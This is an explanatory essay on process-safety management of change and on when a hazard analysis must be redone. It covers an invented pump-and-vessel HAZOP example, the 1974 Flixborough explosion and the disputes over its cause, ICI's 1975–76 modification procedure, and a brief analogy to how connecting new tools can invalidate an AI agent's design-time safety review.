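# Management of change and when a hazard analysis must be redone

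## What a hazard analysis assumes and how a change makes it stale

A hazard analysis is a structured study of how a system could cause harm and what prevents it. Companies that run chemical plants, refineries and other dangerous installations use these studies to decide which protections they need, often because the law requires them to do the analysis. The study describes the system as it was when the team analyzed it. Engineers later replace pumps, operators find quicker ways of working and suppliers alter their products, and any of these changes can make the study's conclusions false.

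Management of change is the procedure an organisation uses to recognise, review, authorise and record a proposed change before it takes effect. Mundy's *Flixborough 50 Years On* recounts that few people appreciated the idea in 1974, when a bypass pipe that had not been formally designed or tested failed at the Flixborough chemical works in England. Regulators have since made such procedures compulsory at many hazardous sites. The hard part is deciding which changes require a company to reopen an old analysis, and when a team must redo the analysis from the beginning.

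### One row of a HAZOP

The hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, is a widely used form of hazard analysis. The British chemical company ICI developed it in the 1960s, according to *Effective revalidation of risk assessments* (2024), a guide from the Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE) Safety Centre. A team of about five to eight people, including designers and the staff who will run the plant, goes through the drawings one pipe or vessel at a time.

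For each part, the team first settles the design intent, which is the range of behaviour the designer wants. It then looks for departures from that intent by combining guide words with properties of the part. The international standard, IEC's *Hazard and operability studies (HAZOP studies)* (2016), lists seven basic guide words: "no", "more", "less", "as well as", "part of", "reverse" and "other than". Combining "more" with "pressure" gives the deviation "more pressure". For a single pipe, seven guide words and four properties (say flow, pressure, temperature and composition) give 28 combinations, though the team skips those that make no sense.

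For each realistic deviation, the team asks what would cause it, what would follow, and which safeguards exist. A safeguard is equipment, a limit or a procedure that the analysis relies on to prevent or reduce harm. If the safeguards look insufficient, the team records an action and names someone to carry it out. Otherwise, it moves on.

Here is one row from an invented study of a pump that feeds solvent into a vessel.

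| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Deviation | More pressure in the vessel |
| Cause | An operator closes the vessel's outlet valve while the pump is running |
| Consequence | Above its rated pressure the vessel could leak or burst and release solvent |
| Safeguard | The vessel's rating is 10 bar, and the pump cannot exceed 8 bar |
| Action | None; the vessel needs no relief valve |

A relief valve opens to let pressure out before a vessel fails. The row's reasoning for leaving one off is ordinary engineering. A centrifugal pump throws liquid outwards with a spinning wheel, the impeller. If the outlet is closed, the pressure rises only to a maximum called the dead-head pressure. Henry's *Overpressure by Design* gives this arrangement as the classic case in which the American pressure-vessel code allows a vessel without a relief device. The dead-head pressure must be lower than the vessel's rating,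 and an experienced team must establish and document that nothing else could overpressure the vessel.

Some years later the production manager wants about 17% more flow, and an engineer orders a larger impeller. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Trim or Replace Impellers on Oversized Pumps* (2006) sets out the usual rules of thumb. Flow rises in proportion to the impeller's diameter D, head (the pressure expressed as a height of liquid) rises with the square of the diameter, and the power that the pump draws rises with the cube. The diameter that takes this pump from 8 bar to 11 bar therefore follows from

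(D₂ / D₁)² = 11 / 8 = 1.375, so D₂ / D₁ = √1.375 ≈ 1.17.

A 200 mm impeller is replaced with one of about 235 mm, but the pump would already exceed the vessel's 10 bar at about 224 mm. These figures are approximate. Chemical Processing's *Centrifugal Pumps Avoid Surprises When Cutting Impellers* warns that the square law generally understates how much head a pump loses with a smaller impeller, so a larger one may add more pressure than calculated.

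Manufacturers build pump casings to take impellers in a range of sizes, so the new impeller may well fit the old casing, and the pump will look the same from outside. A careful engineer will check the motor, because the power demand has gone up by about 60%. But the engineer could overlook the vessel, because the work order is for a pump and the vessel may be some way down the pipe and on a different drawing.

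The row's reasoning is still valid, because a pump that cannot exceed 8 bar cannot overpressure a vessel rated at 10 bar. But the pump in the plant now reaches 11 bar, so the conclusion that the vessel needs no relief valve is false. One bar over the rating would probably not burst a sound vessel, since design codes leave some margin, but the code that Henry describes allows a vessel to go without a relief device only if no credible event can take the pressure above the rating. Here, a single closed valve can. The study is now a stale analysis, which is a hazard analysis with at least one assumption that is no longer true of the system.

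This sort of safeguard is easy to lose because it is a fact about the equipment, such as a pump being too weak to do damage, and not a device that someone can tag. Its only record is its row in the hazard analysis, and some teams would not have written that row, since many record only the problems that need action. The NSW Department of Planning's *HAZOP Guidelines* (2011) accept this practice in most cases but tell teams to record the safeguards even where no action follows, so that nobody later removes one through ignorance.

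### Deliberate change, drift and new knowledge

Replacing the impeller is a deliberate change to equipment, but a deliberate change need not involve equipment. A pump lifts liquid to the same height whatever the liquid's density, and the pressure is that height multiplied by gravity and the density. With a solvent of 800 kg per cubic metre, 8 bar corresponds to a height of about 102 metres. If the plant keeps the old impeller but switches to a water-based solution of 1,100 kg per cubic metre, the same height gives 11 bar, and the row fails in the same way.

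In both versions, a change in one place undermines the analysis of another. *Plant modification / Change procedures*, guidance from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), warns that a change may affect parts of the plant "quite remote from the source of the change" and advises companies to consider the whole plant when assessing a change. Relief systems seem to be often overlooked. *Will It Really Make That Much of a Difference?*, a paper for relief-system and process-safety engineers, reports from its authors' experience that staff do not always recognise that an operational change might affect the relief system.

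Drift can make a hazard analysis stale without anyone deciding to change the plant. In the example, corrosion could thin the vessel's wall until it can no longer hold 8 bar, even with the original pump still in place. The way equipment is used can also drift. The IChemE Safety Centre describes a safety device that an earlier study assumed would operate no more than once a year, but plant data showed it operating once a month. The device may still work as well as it did, but the plant depends on it at least twelve times as often as the study assumed. If it fails on one demand in a hundred (an invented figure), the company should expect a failure about every eight years instead of about once a century.

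Gradual drift can be hard to distinguish from deliberate change. *A Systems Approach to Risk Management Through Leading Safety Indicators* (Leveson, 2015) describes how, before the 1984 gas release at the Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, staff had switched off the refrigeration unit that kept a toxic chemical cool and raised the threshold of the high-temperature alarm to match. Somebody must have decided on each step, but Union Carbide had ordered cost cuts without considering how they might conflict with safety. Small savings can add up to a substantial change in a plant even when no one thinks of them as modifications.

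New knowledge can make an analysis stale even when the plant is exactly as the team described it. The row in the example relies on the pump being the only source of pressure. If a laboratory test later shows that the solvent can react and give off heat at a temperature the vessel might reach, the vessel has a second way to overpressure, which was already there when the team did the analysis. The IChemE Safety Centre lists a previously unknown heat-producing reaction among the things a later review should look for. Leveson gives an example from aviation. Boeing's estimate for the lithium-ion batteries on its 787 airliner assumed one event of a certain kind in 10 million flight hours, but two occurred in the first 52,000 hours, a rate nearly 400 times higher, and no modification had made the estimate wrong. As with a new impeller, people are relying on a conclusion that is no longer supported.

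### Triggers, and two ways of getting them wrong

A company cannot redo every hazard analysis every day, so it needs triggers. A trigger is an event, date or observation that requires someone to reopen an analysis.

A proposed change triggers management of change. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration's rule, *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals*, requires employers to consider how a change will affect safety and health before they make it. It exempts only a "replacement in kind", which satisfies the original design specification. The review happens early enough to prevent harm, for example while the old impeller is still in the pump. However, the trigger works only if someone recognizes that a modification counts as a change, and it offers little protection against corrosion or an undiscovered reaction, because nobody proposes them.

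A review on a fixed schedule can begin without such insight. OSHA also requires employers to update and revalidate their process hazard analysis, its name for the hazard analysis of a covered process, at least every five years, so that it stays consistent with the current process. But if an engineer fits the larger impeller one month after a revalidation and nobody reviews the change, the row can stay false for four years and eleven months, and even then the next team has to notice the error.

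The remaining trigger is an observed failure of an assumption, such as a gauge on the vessel reading 10.5 bar or a monthly count of safety-device activations twelve times the expected figure. British law combines this kind of trigger with a deadline. *Review of safety reports*, a regulation for major-hazard sites, requires the operator to review its safety report within five years, and also after a major accident or whenever new facts or technical knowledge, including lessons from near misses, justify it. Leveson proposes that managers look for such failures by listing the assumptions behind a safety design and checking during operation whether each still holds. For changes that designers can foresee, she suggests "signposts", which are conditions set in advance that trigger a planned response. In the example, a signpost could be a note beside the row to reopen it if anyone changes the impeller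 or the liquid. The note would take little effort to write, and it would alert the engineer with the work order to the link between the pump and the vessel.

Observation can catch drift and new knowledge that would not appear in a change request, but sometimes the evidence that an assumption has failed is the accident itself.

However a company sets its triggers, it can miss a change that matters, as with the impeller, or review many changes that don't. Unnecessary reviews can take up a lot of staff time. Suppose a site makes 500 changes a year, and ten of them undermine something in a hazard analysis (both numbers are invented). If a team of five spends half a day on every change, the reviews take 1,250 working days a year, roughly the full-time work of six people, and 490 of the 500 meetings find nothing. Mundy points out that a slow process delays safety improvements and tempts people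 to go around it. Too much reviewing can therefore also cause a company to miss changes that matter.

Most procedures deal with this through screening, the first decision on whether a change needs review and how detailed the review should be. HSE asks companies to have written procedures for deciding what level of HAZOP a modification needs, if any, taking into account the extent of the change, the worst accident it could lead to and any earlier HAZOP of the same item. The earlier HAZOP matters most for the impeller, because the job looks small and only someone who looks up the old row will learn that a vessel's protection depends on the pump not becoming more powerful.

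### The same problem in an AI agent

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps by calling tools, which are functions or services such as a file editor, a database or a mail system. A permission is what the agent's credentials and settings allow it to do with a tool, for instance to read a database but not alter it. The agent's environment is everything else it encounters while working, including documents, websites, other programs and people. In a design-time review, an organisation assesses an agent's hazards before deploying it. Such a review might conclude that an agent cannot leak customer records because none of its tools can send anything outside the company. If somebody later connects a mail tool, that conclusion fails just as the 8-bar row did.

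## Flixborough, 1974: a bypass pipe that nobody reviewed

In the earlier example, a stronger pump made an old conclusion about pressure false. At Flixborough a weaker pipe had the same effect, although the pressure stayed much as it had always been. The works belonged to Nypro (UK), which made the raw material for a type of nylon. At about 4.53 pm on Saturday 1 June 1974, a vapour cloud exploded there with the force of 15 to 45 tonnes of TNT. It killed 28 people, 18 of them in the control room, and damaged 1,821 houses. The toll would have been much higher on a weekday. A Court of Inquiry heard 173 witnesses and published its findings in the Department of Employment's *The Flixborough disaster* (1975).

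### From the crack to the restart

The explosion came from a section of the plant where six large reactors stood in a row, each lower than the one before so that liquid flowed through them by gravity. They held cyclohexane, a liquid much like petrol, at 155 °C and a pressure of about 8.8 kg/cm² (1 kg/cm² is close to 1 bar). Cyclohexane boils at about 80 °C at atmospheric pressure, so a large leak would quickly turn to vapour. Short pipes, 28 inches in diameter, joined the reactors, and each pipe contained a bellows, a corrugated metal tube that changes length as the equipment heats and cools.

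On the evening of 27 March 1974 staff found cyclohexane leaking from Reactor 5. The next morning the plant manager saw a crack about six feet long in its steel shell. Managers and engineers met the same day and decided to take the reactor out, connect Reactor 4 to Reactor 6 with a bypass pipe, and restart with the remaining five. According to the Court, only the engineer for that area of the plant was seriously worried about restarting before anyone had explained the crack or inspected the other reactors. The rest seem to have regarded the bypass as a routine plumbing job. Nobody at the meeting noticed that the two openings the pipe had to connect were at different heights.

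The openings were 28 inches wide, but the largest suitable pipe on site was 20 inches. Staff calculated that it could carry the flow and that, as a straight pipe, it could withstand the working pressure. But one opening was higher than the other, so fitters welded three lengths of pipe into a dog-leg, working from a chalk drawing on the workshop floor. They bolted it between the two existing bellows and rested it on scaffold poles, which were there to carry its weight during assembly. The area engineer had sketched stronger supports fixed to the reactors' concrete base, but nobody built them and he did not insist.

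The fitters finished making the pipe by the evening of 29 March, and the section was running again by 4 am on 1 April. The Court praised the welding and did not blame the people who made and installed the bypass. It did not think anyone had knowingly accepted a danger to resume production, but it had no doubt that the wish to resume made people overlook one. Waiting for the other reactors to be inspected would have kept the plant shut for several more days, and the Court believed somebody would then have had time to recognise at least some of the design problems.

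### Why the bypass was unstable

In a rigid pipe, the metal wall holds the pipe together against the pressure inside. A bellows is too flexible lengthwise to do this, so the pressure pushes the pipework on either side of it apart, and something solid has to hold that pipework in place. The size of the push, or thrust, is the pressure multiplied by the area it acts on. A 28-inch bore is 71.1 cm across and has an area of about 3,970 cm², which gives

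8.8 kg/cm² × 3,970 cm² ≈ 35,000 kg, or 35 tonnes.

The Court put the thrust at about 38 tonnes. The difference arises because the corrugations bulge out beyond the bore and the pressure also pushes on their inner faces. Engineers therefore calculate the thrust using the mean of the corrugations' inside and outside diameters. *Froude Modeling of the Flixborough "By-Pass" Pipe* (Teng-yang, Sollows and Venart) gives this mean diameter as 749 mm. The area is then about 4,406 cm² and the thrust 38.8 tonnes, close to the Court's figure.

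The upper bellows pushed the bypass towards Reactor 6, and the lower one pushed it back towards Reactor 4. Had the two been in line, these forces would simply have squeezed the pipe from both ends. But the upper force acted 356 mm above the lower one, so together they tried to turn the pipe, raising its upper end and lowering the other. The bellows had to resist this with a sideways force at each end. Teng-yang and colleagues' dimensions put the centres of the bellows about 4.14 m apart, so the sideways force comes to roughly

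38 tonnes × 0.356 m / 4.14 m ≈ 3.3 tonnes.

The Court's figure is 2.8 tonnes, presumably because it took a slightly longer distance between the bellows. Either figure is a serious problem because bellows of this kind should carry no sideways force (shear). Under enough shear, a bellows suddenly bulges out of line and stays that way, which engineers call squirm. The same forces also bent the pipe at its two welded corners.

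The scaffold poles gave some support from below, but nothing held the pipe down. During April or May, one witness noticed that it seemed to lift slightly off the poles when under pressure. The bellows manufacturer's guide had a clear warning, with diagrams, against putting two bellows out of line in one pipe without adequate support. The Court thought Nypro's engineers would have seen that their design was unsafe if they had read the guide.

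### A leak test and a safety valve

Before the restart, staff filled the section with nitrogen, first to 4 kg/cm² and then to 9, to check for leaks. After one repair, they found no leaks. This showed that the joints were tight, but it was weak evidence that the bypass was strong enough. The test pressure was only about 2% above the working pressure, while the safety valves on the reactors did not open until 11 kg/cm². Thrust rises in proportion to pressure, so the bypass had withstood about 39 tonnes and might have to withstand more than 47. Staff also tested the section before heating the plant, and hot bellows squirm at a lower pressure than cold ones.

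The relevant British Standard called for a test with water at no less than 1.3 times the "design pressure". Water hardly compresses, so a pipe that bursts during a water test releases much less energy than one full of gas. The Court noted that the nitrogen test could itself have seriously injured or killed someone. It believed a test to the standard would almost certainly have broken the bypass and so prevented the disaster. Whether it was right depends partly on what "design pressure" meant, which the standard left unclear. If it meant the safety-valve setting, the test would have been at 14.3 kg/cm² and the Court was very probably right. If it meant the working pressure, the test would have been at 11.4 kg/cm², and failure would have been less certain, because cold bellows in later experiments squirmed at between 11.2 and 11.6 kg/cm².

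The safety valves also mattered during start-up. While heating the cyclohexane, operators closed the waste gas line to avoid losing nitrogen, which also cut off the automatic pressure control. The pressure then rose with the temperature, and it would overshoot 8.8 kg/cm² if there was too much nitrogen in the system. At least one technician used to let it reach 9.1 or 9.2 kg/cm² before having the line opened to vent the excess. The Court stated twice that this was harmless in the plant as originally designed, because the safety valves would release any serious overpressure.

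That reasoning holds only if everything connected to the reactors can withstand 11 kg/cm², and the bypass could not be relied on to do so.

| Pressure in kg/cm² | Original plant | Plant with the bypass |
|---|---|---|
| Normal working pressure | 8.8 | 8.8 |
| Pressure an operator might allow during start-up | 9.2 | 9.2 |
| Safety valves open | 11 | 11 |
| Pressure at which a part might fail when hot | Above 11 | From about 9.2 |

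Only the bottom row changed. The safety valves and the technician's habit were the same as before, but the valves would now open too late to protect the weakest part of the system. An engineer who checked the valves after the restart would have found nothing wrong with them. To find the problem, the engineer would have had to identify what the valves protected and check whether it was still as strong as the designers had assumed.

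On 29 May Nypro shut the plant down to repair an unrelated leak, and operators began restarting it early on 1 June. The pressure rose unusually fast, probably because nitrogen was leaking into the system. Nitrogen was also in short supply, with no delivery due until midnight, so the operators had a reason to vent as little as possible. Around noon a technician vented after the pressure had reached 9.1 or 9.2. The Court thought it quite possible that the afternoon shift let the pressure return to that level or slightly higher, this time with Reactors 4 and 6 at about 155 °C. The bypass had not previously been exposed to that pressure at that temperature. Nobody can confirm that the pressure rose again, because the explosion killed everyone in the control room and destroyed the records. The Court found no fault with the operators, who were relying on a judgement that had been sound until the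 end of March.

### Cooling water and a vacant post

Two earlier changes led to the bypass. In the first, staff sprayed cooling water on Reactor 5 to dilute cyclohexane escaping from small leaks. The water contained nitrates from a treatment additive. Nitrates can crack mild steel under stress, and metallurgists later established that they had cracked the reactor. A stainless-steel lining on the inside kept the crack from leaking until it was several feet long.

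Spraying water on a leak hardly looks like a modification, so it might have escaped review even at a company with a procedure for changes. A review that followed every step properly could also have approved it. Mundy doubts that a review would necessarily have caught the danger. The review would have needed a chemist who knew what was in the water and an engineer who knew what could corrode the shell. According to the Court, Nypro's management did not know of the danger when staff used the water, and other chemical companies might still have been unaware of it in 1975.

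The second change was in the staff. Nypro's works engineer, a chartered mechanical engineer, left early in 1974, and the company had not replaced him by June. The man who coordinated the engineering department after he left had an electrical background, and the Court considered him unqualified for the role. None of the engineers under him was a professionally qualified mechanical engineer, and the two most senior managers were chemical engineers. Nypro knew about the weakness and had told its engineers that they could call on a senior engineer from a subsidiary of the National Coal Board, one of its owners. But nobody consulted that engineer about the bypass. He told the Court that, if asked, he would have insisted on inspecting the other reactors and finding the cause of the crack before any restart.

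In *Lessons for Managers and Engineers Today*, Turney (2024) calls the departure an organisational change, though one forced on the company. It seems to have been the most damaging of the three. The Center for Chemical Process Safety's *Building Process Safety Culture* (2005) notes that Nypro had no adequate system for evaluating changes. Without one, Nypro probably had no better protection against a bad modification than a qualified engineer. After the engineer left, the others could still have asked for help, but only if they realised they needed it.

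### What broke the bypass

Everyone at the inquiry agreed that the main escape of cyclohexane came from the bypass, but they disagreed about what had broken it. Investigators built a replica at the works with new bellows and heated it to 160 °C. The bellows squirmed without tearing at 9.8 kg/cm² and burst only at 14.6 kg/cm². In a separate cold test, the pipe did not buckle until 18.5 kg/cm². No experiment reproduced a complete collapse near the working pressure.

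David Newland, an engineering professor at Sheffield, argued from a calculation that when stiff bellows squirm, the pipe swings round so fast that its momentum can make it jack-knife at the lower corner and tear the bellows apart. The replica's bellows were softer than average, which would explain why they squirmed without tearing. Newland calculated that the whole sequence had a low probability under the conditions that might have arisen on 1 June. The Court accepted his account but said that a more probable explanation would readily displace it.

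The main rival theory started from a 50-inch split that investigators found in an 8-inch pipe near the bypass. John Cox, a consultant advising Nypro, and two experts retained by its insurers argued that this pipe had failed first. In their account, cyclohexane leaked from a valve with two loose bolts and caught fire, and a jet of flame weakened a bend in the pipe until it split. Vapour from the split then exploded and knocked down the bypass.

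The Court agreed that the bolts had probably been loose, but it found most of the later steps improbable. Operators would have noticed a long fire, so the flame had about 20 minutes to heat the bend to about 925 °C. In the theory, an insulated aluminium box round the valve directed the flame, so the box had to stay intact even though the aluminium melted at about 650 °C. A sprinkler also had to stay off, although its sensor was a foot above the valve and responded at 68 °C. Keith Gugan, one of the theory's supporters, conceded under questioning that the sensor would most likely have detected such a fire. The Court thought it more likely that the 8-inch pipe had split in the fires after the main explosion. No witness reliably described two separate failures.

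The Court compared the theory to balancing ten billiard balls on top of one another. If ten independent steps each had an even chance of happening (an invented and rather generous figure), the chance of all ten happening would be less than one in a thousand. This is a good reason to prefer Newland's account to Cox's, but it doesn't make Newland's account likely, and it has no bearing on explanations that nobody had yet put to the Court.

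Several explanations have appeared since. Teng-yang and colleagues propose that the flow of liquid shook the bypass until metal fatigue tore one bellows, after which the rest could fail at normal pressure. The bypass had doubled the drop between neighbouring vessels, and in a one-sixth scale model the water surged and the pipe visibly oscillated. Scaled up to full size, the main disturbances came at about 0.6 to 2.8 cycles per second, and they estimate that the real assembly would naturally have vibrated along its length at 3 to 5. The two ranges are close enough to take the proposal seriously, especially as the full-scale tests were done without flow. But the estimate comes from a much simplified calculation, and the model's rubber joints did not reproduce the stiffness of the bellows. Experimenters working for the Court had also tried and failed to make a small crack in a squirmed bellows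 grow by applying an oscillating load.

In 1975 the chemist Ralph King proposed another theory, that a layer of water in a reactor had mixed suddenly with the hot cyclohexane and boiled. Turney reports that later experiments for HSE produced a pressure rise of almost 4 bar in this way, enough to exceed the safety-valve setting. This would explain why the bypass failed on that day after two months of service. It would also mean that another unreviewed change may have played a part. Nypro had switched off the reactors' stirrers in late 1973 to save electricity during a miners' overtime ban, and left them off because the process seemed to run just as well. Ramin Abhari, a process engineer who wrote a graphic novel about the disaster, thinks this decision contributed to it.

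Cox did not give up his theory either. At a London meeting covered by Operations Engineer (2007), he cited a soot-covered fan rotor as evidence of an earlier explosion. It had landed 50 metres away, in a direction that did not fit the main blast. Jim Venart, who co-wrote the scale-model study, defended the torn-bellows theory, but the bellows manufacturer disputed his claim that the pipe had vibrated near its natural frequency. Tinham (2014) points out in *Flixborough revisited* that the two theories are not entirely incompatible. The question is still open, and the regulator, HSE, accepts in its summary, *Flixborough (Nypro UK) Explosion 1st June 1974*, that a fire on the 8-inch pipe may have caused the rupture.

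Cox and Venart agreed that the design of the bypass was the ultimate cause, and King thought the pressure surge would probably not have ruptured a well-built plant, so the dispute does little to weaken the case against the modification. But it affects what a review would have had to discover. A proper pressure test might have exposed the weakness the Court described. It could easily have missed vibration damage, which would take time to build up, and it would not have revealed anything about the stirrers.

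### What the Court recommended

Paragraph 209, one of two containing the Court's main recommendations, deals with equipment. The Court recommended that companies design, build, test and maintain any modification to the same standards as the original plant. After a significant modification to a pressure system containing hazardous materials, an officially recognised person should inspect and test the system before the company uses it again. The Court also wanted the rules on modifying steam boilers extended to such systems, "design pressure" defined more clearly in the British Standard, and water testing made compulsory.

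According to paragraph 210, engineers should learn the basics of other branches of engineering, and managers should take special care over decisions that would normally fall to the holder of a vacant post. At Nypro, that would have meant referring the bypass to the outside engineer.

When the report reached Parliament in May 1975, the minister Harold Walker said he was astonished that apparently no regulations covered pressurised processes of this kind (Hansard, 1975). He told the House of Commons that work on new regulations would begin urgently. Broader British and European laws on major hazards followed later.

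If the Court was right about the cause, these recommendations would probably have prevented the Flixborough disaster. A bypass as strong as the original plant would have withstood 11 kg/cm², and the old judgement about start-up pressure would have remained true. But the recommendations set standards for the modification and do not say how to find its effects on the rest of the plant. The larger impeller in the pump example could meet them all. An engineer could buy it from the original manufacturer, and a competent inspector could test and pass the pump, but the vessel downstream would still lose its protection. The recommendations are even harder to apply to the nitrate-treated water, because nobody designed or built anything.

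The recommendations also depend on people recognising which changes matter. The Court wanted an independent inspection after a "significant" modification but did not define the word, and the people at the meeting on 28 March would probably not have applied it to what they saw as plumbing. The advice about vacant posts has the same problem, because those people did not realise that their decision needed a mechanical engineer. Broader training might have helped them see this.

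The government had asked the Court only for immediate lessons and had given the wider questions to a committee of experts. The Court thought a repetition very unlikely because it attributed the disaster to a coincidence of unlikely errors in one modification. That may be true of the exact combination at Nypro, but it is less convincing as a general forecast, since most plants will at some time have a key post vacant and a repair that managers want to finish quickly. At ICI, Trevor Kletz was soon working on what the Court had left out, a routine way to look for the side effects of a modification before it was made.

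## ICI's procedure for plant modifications, 1975–1976

Trevor Kletz was safety adviser to ICI's Petrochemicals Division, headquartered at Wilton in north-east England. He wrote a monthly newsletter about things that had gone wrong at ICI and elsewhere. By the mid-1970s its circulation was about 2,500, according to Kletz's *Accidents of the Next 15 Years?* (2008), and its readers included other companies, universities and HSE.

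He was already worried about small modifications before Flixborough. ICI's *Safety Newsletter No. 63*, from April 1974, described a leak of liquefied petroleum gas from a drain valve. Somebody had screwed a brass valve meant for central heating onto the pipe, although ICI's standards did not allow screwed joints on such a line. The company had earlier spent £30,000 making that plant's gas equipment safer. ICI's formal system for checking spending proposals did not usually cover jobs that a foreman could authorise with a chit.

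From February 1975, groups of managers and engineers met almost every week to discuss incidents like this one and decide how to prevent them. Safety Newsletter 83, *Must Plant Modifications Lead to Accidents?* (Kletz, 1976), set out the incidents and the resulting procedure. Kletz thought that people had known how to prevent every accident, but that nobody had seen the hazard or asked the right question. The procedure therefore had a rule about who must authorise a change, a form to prompt the right questions, and training to convince people that they needed both.

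### Who signs, and what they check

Before anyone modified a plant or process, a competent manager and a competent engineer had to authorise the change in writing. These were normally the plant manager and the plant engineer. A specialist also had to approve changes to instruments or electrical equipment. The rule applied to temporary and permanent changes, however cheap. In Britain a plant manager was at the lowest level of professional management, roughly equivalent to an American supervisor, so people who knew the plant still made the decision. But the procedure took that decision away from foremen, and Kletz expected some of them to resent this. He advised managers to involve foremen in designing modifications.

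Before signing, the manager and engineer had to pay particular attention to eight points:

1. The plant needs the same number and size of relief valves as before.
2. The electrical area classification, which shows where flammable gas may be present and so what electrical equipment is allowed, stays the same.
3. The change does not affect alarms or trips (devices that shut equipment down automatically).
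4. Nothing else about the change reduces safety.
5. The work follows the appropriate engineering standards.
6. The materials and the standard of fabrication are right.
7. No equipment faces conditions beyond its design basis unless someone has checked that it can withstand them.
8. Staff make any necessary changes to operating conditions.

If a change did affect one of the first three, the signatories had to specify what else the plant needed.

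Points 5 and 6 largely match the Flixborough Court's recommendation that a modification should meet the standards of the original plant. Points 1, 3 and 7 go further, because they concern equipment that the person doing the job may never touch. In the pump example, point 7 is the most likely to prompt an engineer to consider the vessel as well as the larger impeller.

Kletz wanted a definition of "modification" wide enough to cover every incident he described. His suggested definition covers any change or addition to equipment that may alter flow, temperature, pressure, composition or corrosivity, under normal or abnormal conditions. It includes changing the size of a valve or pump and altering supports and foundations. It excludes equipment that does not touch the process and cannot affect it.

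The definition usefully mentions abnormal conditions, since a relief valve isn't needed in normal operation. But it focuses on equipment, while ICI's rule also covered process changes, and the newsletter extended its principles to new catalysts, raw materials and operating conditions. Someone who read only the definition could still fail to count Nypro's cooling water as a modification.

### A form in place of a HAZOP

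ICI used HAZOP on new plants, but Kletz thought it too cumbersome for minor modifications because nobody could assemble a team for every small change. A checklist is quicker, but people do not check what is not on it. Someone therefore keeps adding items until the list is so long, and has so many irrelevant items, that people stop using it.

The top half of ICI's Safety Assessment form listed about 60 factors that a change might affect, from temperature and flash point to shutdown methods and the loads on bellows. The assessors underlined those that the proposal would change. The bottom half had 18 yes-or-no questions, with space to describe any problem and recommend an action.

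| Group | Does the proposal… |
|---|---|
| Relief and blowdown | (1) introduce or alter a possible cause of too much or too little pressure, or of a change in temperature? (2) risk creating a vacuum? (3) affect equipment that protects against too much or too little pressure? |
| Area classification | (4) introduce or move a possible leak of flammable material? (5) alter the composition or physical properties of the process material? (6) add or alter electrical equipment? |
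| Safety equipment | (7) require more of it? (8) affect what is already there? |
| Operation and design | (9) add or alter hardware? (10) bring codes of practice or specifications into play? (11) affect the process or equipment upstream or downstream? (12) affect safe access, places of work or layout? (13) require a different inspection frequency? (14) affect trips or alarms, or require more of them? (15) affect the stability or control of the reaction? (16) affect operating or maintenance procedures, or require new ones? (17) alter effluent or its disposal? (18) alter the noise level? |

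An engineer in a hurry could answer all of these in a minute. For the larger impeller, question 11 should prompt the engineer to consider the vessel, but the engineer could just as easily write "no". Kletz warned that without the top half, the questions could soon become "a perfunctory series of ticks". Someone who has just underlined "pressure" at least has a reason to wonder where the extra pressure will go. Kletz also wanted two or three people to complete the form together, because much of HAZOP's value came from what he called the "conflict of minds". He wanted them to attach a simple diagram every time.

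The form therefore kept HAZOP's broad prompts and some of its arguments but dropped its systematic, pipe-by-pipe search. To make up for this, Kletz advised people to assume, until somebody had proved otherwise, that any isolation valve would cut some equipment off from its relief valve and that any new line would contaminate or overpressure something.

An accident at another company shows why this is good advice. A start-up team had an extra valve fitted to a line of heat exchangers because it might be useful. The design contractor told them it was unnecessary but not that it was unsafe. The last exchanger was protected by a relief valve on the vessel beyond it, and closing the new valve cut the exchanger off from that relief valve. The exchanger, which had a design pressure of about 3.4 bar, burst at about 28 bar and caused a major fire.

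Presuming the worst works less well when nobody can foresee what could go wrong. One design team worried that cold ethylene gas from a tank's vent stack would drift down to the ground and ignite, so it decided to disperse the gas with steam. Water from the steam ran down the stack, froze and blocked it, and the tank ruptured. The team had agreed the change more than a year before start-up, so haste was probably not the problem. Question 3 would have drawn attention to the stack, which was the tank's outlet for excess pressure, but someone would still have had to realise that ice could block it. Kletz accepted that the form's results would be no better than the knowledge and ability of the staff who filled it in.

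Others thought that small changes should still have a HAZOP. Turney (2014), in *Flixborough*, quotes an article in the first issue of the *Loss Prevention Bulletin*, published within months of the explosion, that recommended a thorough HAZOP even for minor modifications. Olsen (2021), in *Hazard Identification and Risk Assessment for Smaller Changes*, argues that a company should use its standard method for every process change and hold a smaller meeting for small ones. For a single component, this may take only an hour or two. At two hours each, the reviews in the earlier example would take half as long. They would still occupy about three people full time, but the case against HAZOP would be considerably weaker.

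Olsen describes one of these small reviews, which found that a new gas valve would close completely at shutdown, whereas the old one had stayed 6% open. This would trap a pocket of gas. The hazard was minor, but no one had noticed it at several other plants that had already made the same change.

### Twelve assumptions that no longer held

In a relief and blowdown review, engineers check that each relief valve is large enough and in the right place, and that the system behind it can safely carry away what it releases. At one plant, staff repeated this review a year after start-up. The start-up team had known that modifications could have side effects and had tried to look for them each time, but in the repeat review staff found twelve cases in which an assumption of the original review was no longer true. The remedies were adding relief valves, fitting larger ones or moving a valve. Kletz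 describes several of these cases.

In one case, a vessel had gained a second inlet line. The relief valve could release the full flow from the original line with all the exits closed. Suppose, using invented figures, that the original line delivers 10 tonnes an hour, the new line delivers 6 and the valve can release 10. The valve can handle either line alone, and an engineer who checked it against only the new line would have found 4 tonnes an hour of spare capacity. But with both lines open and the exits closed, 16 tonnes an hour go in and about 10 come out, so the pressure keeps rising after the valve has opened.

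Another vessel's protection depended on the limits of a pump, as in the 8-bar example. The designers had made the vessel strong enough for the pump's maximum pressure, so they had not sized the relief valve for the pump's maximum flow. In service, the pump produced about 1.4 bar more than its design figure. If somebody closed the vessel's exit while the pump was running, the pump could overpressure the vessel, and the relief valve would be too small to prevent it. Nobody had fitted a larger impeller, and the pump may well have been too powerful from the beginning.

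Elsewhere the designers had relied on two non-return valves, which let fluid through in only one direction, to prevent backflow into a vessel. The valves were on the same line, and both corroded. The designers had sized the relief valve assuming no backflow, so it might now be too small. If each non-return valve fails one time in a hundred and the failures are independent, both will fail together only once in 10,000 times (again, invented figures), but a shared cause such as corrosion makes joint failure more likely. Kletz later reprinted advice from 1977 to inspect important non-return valves regularly and, when using two, to choose different types so that one cause is less likely to disable both.

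Only the extra inlet was clearly a modification, although the newsletter presents all three cases as a lesson about modifications. In the other two, people learned the pump's true strength and corrosion developed gradually, so a review of proposed changes would probably have missed both. Kletz recommended that every new plant repeat its relief and blowdown review about a year after start-up, which would have worked for all three cases. US rules later introduced a similar requirement, revalidation every five years.

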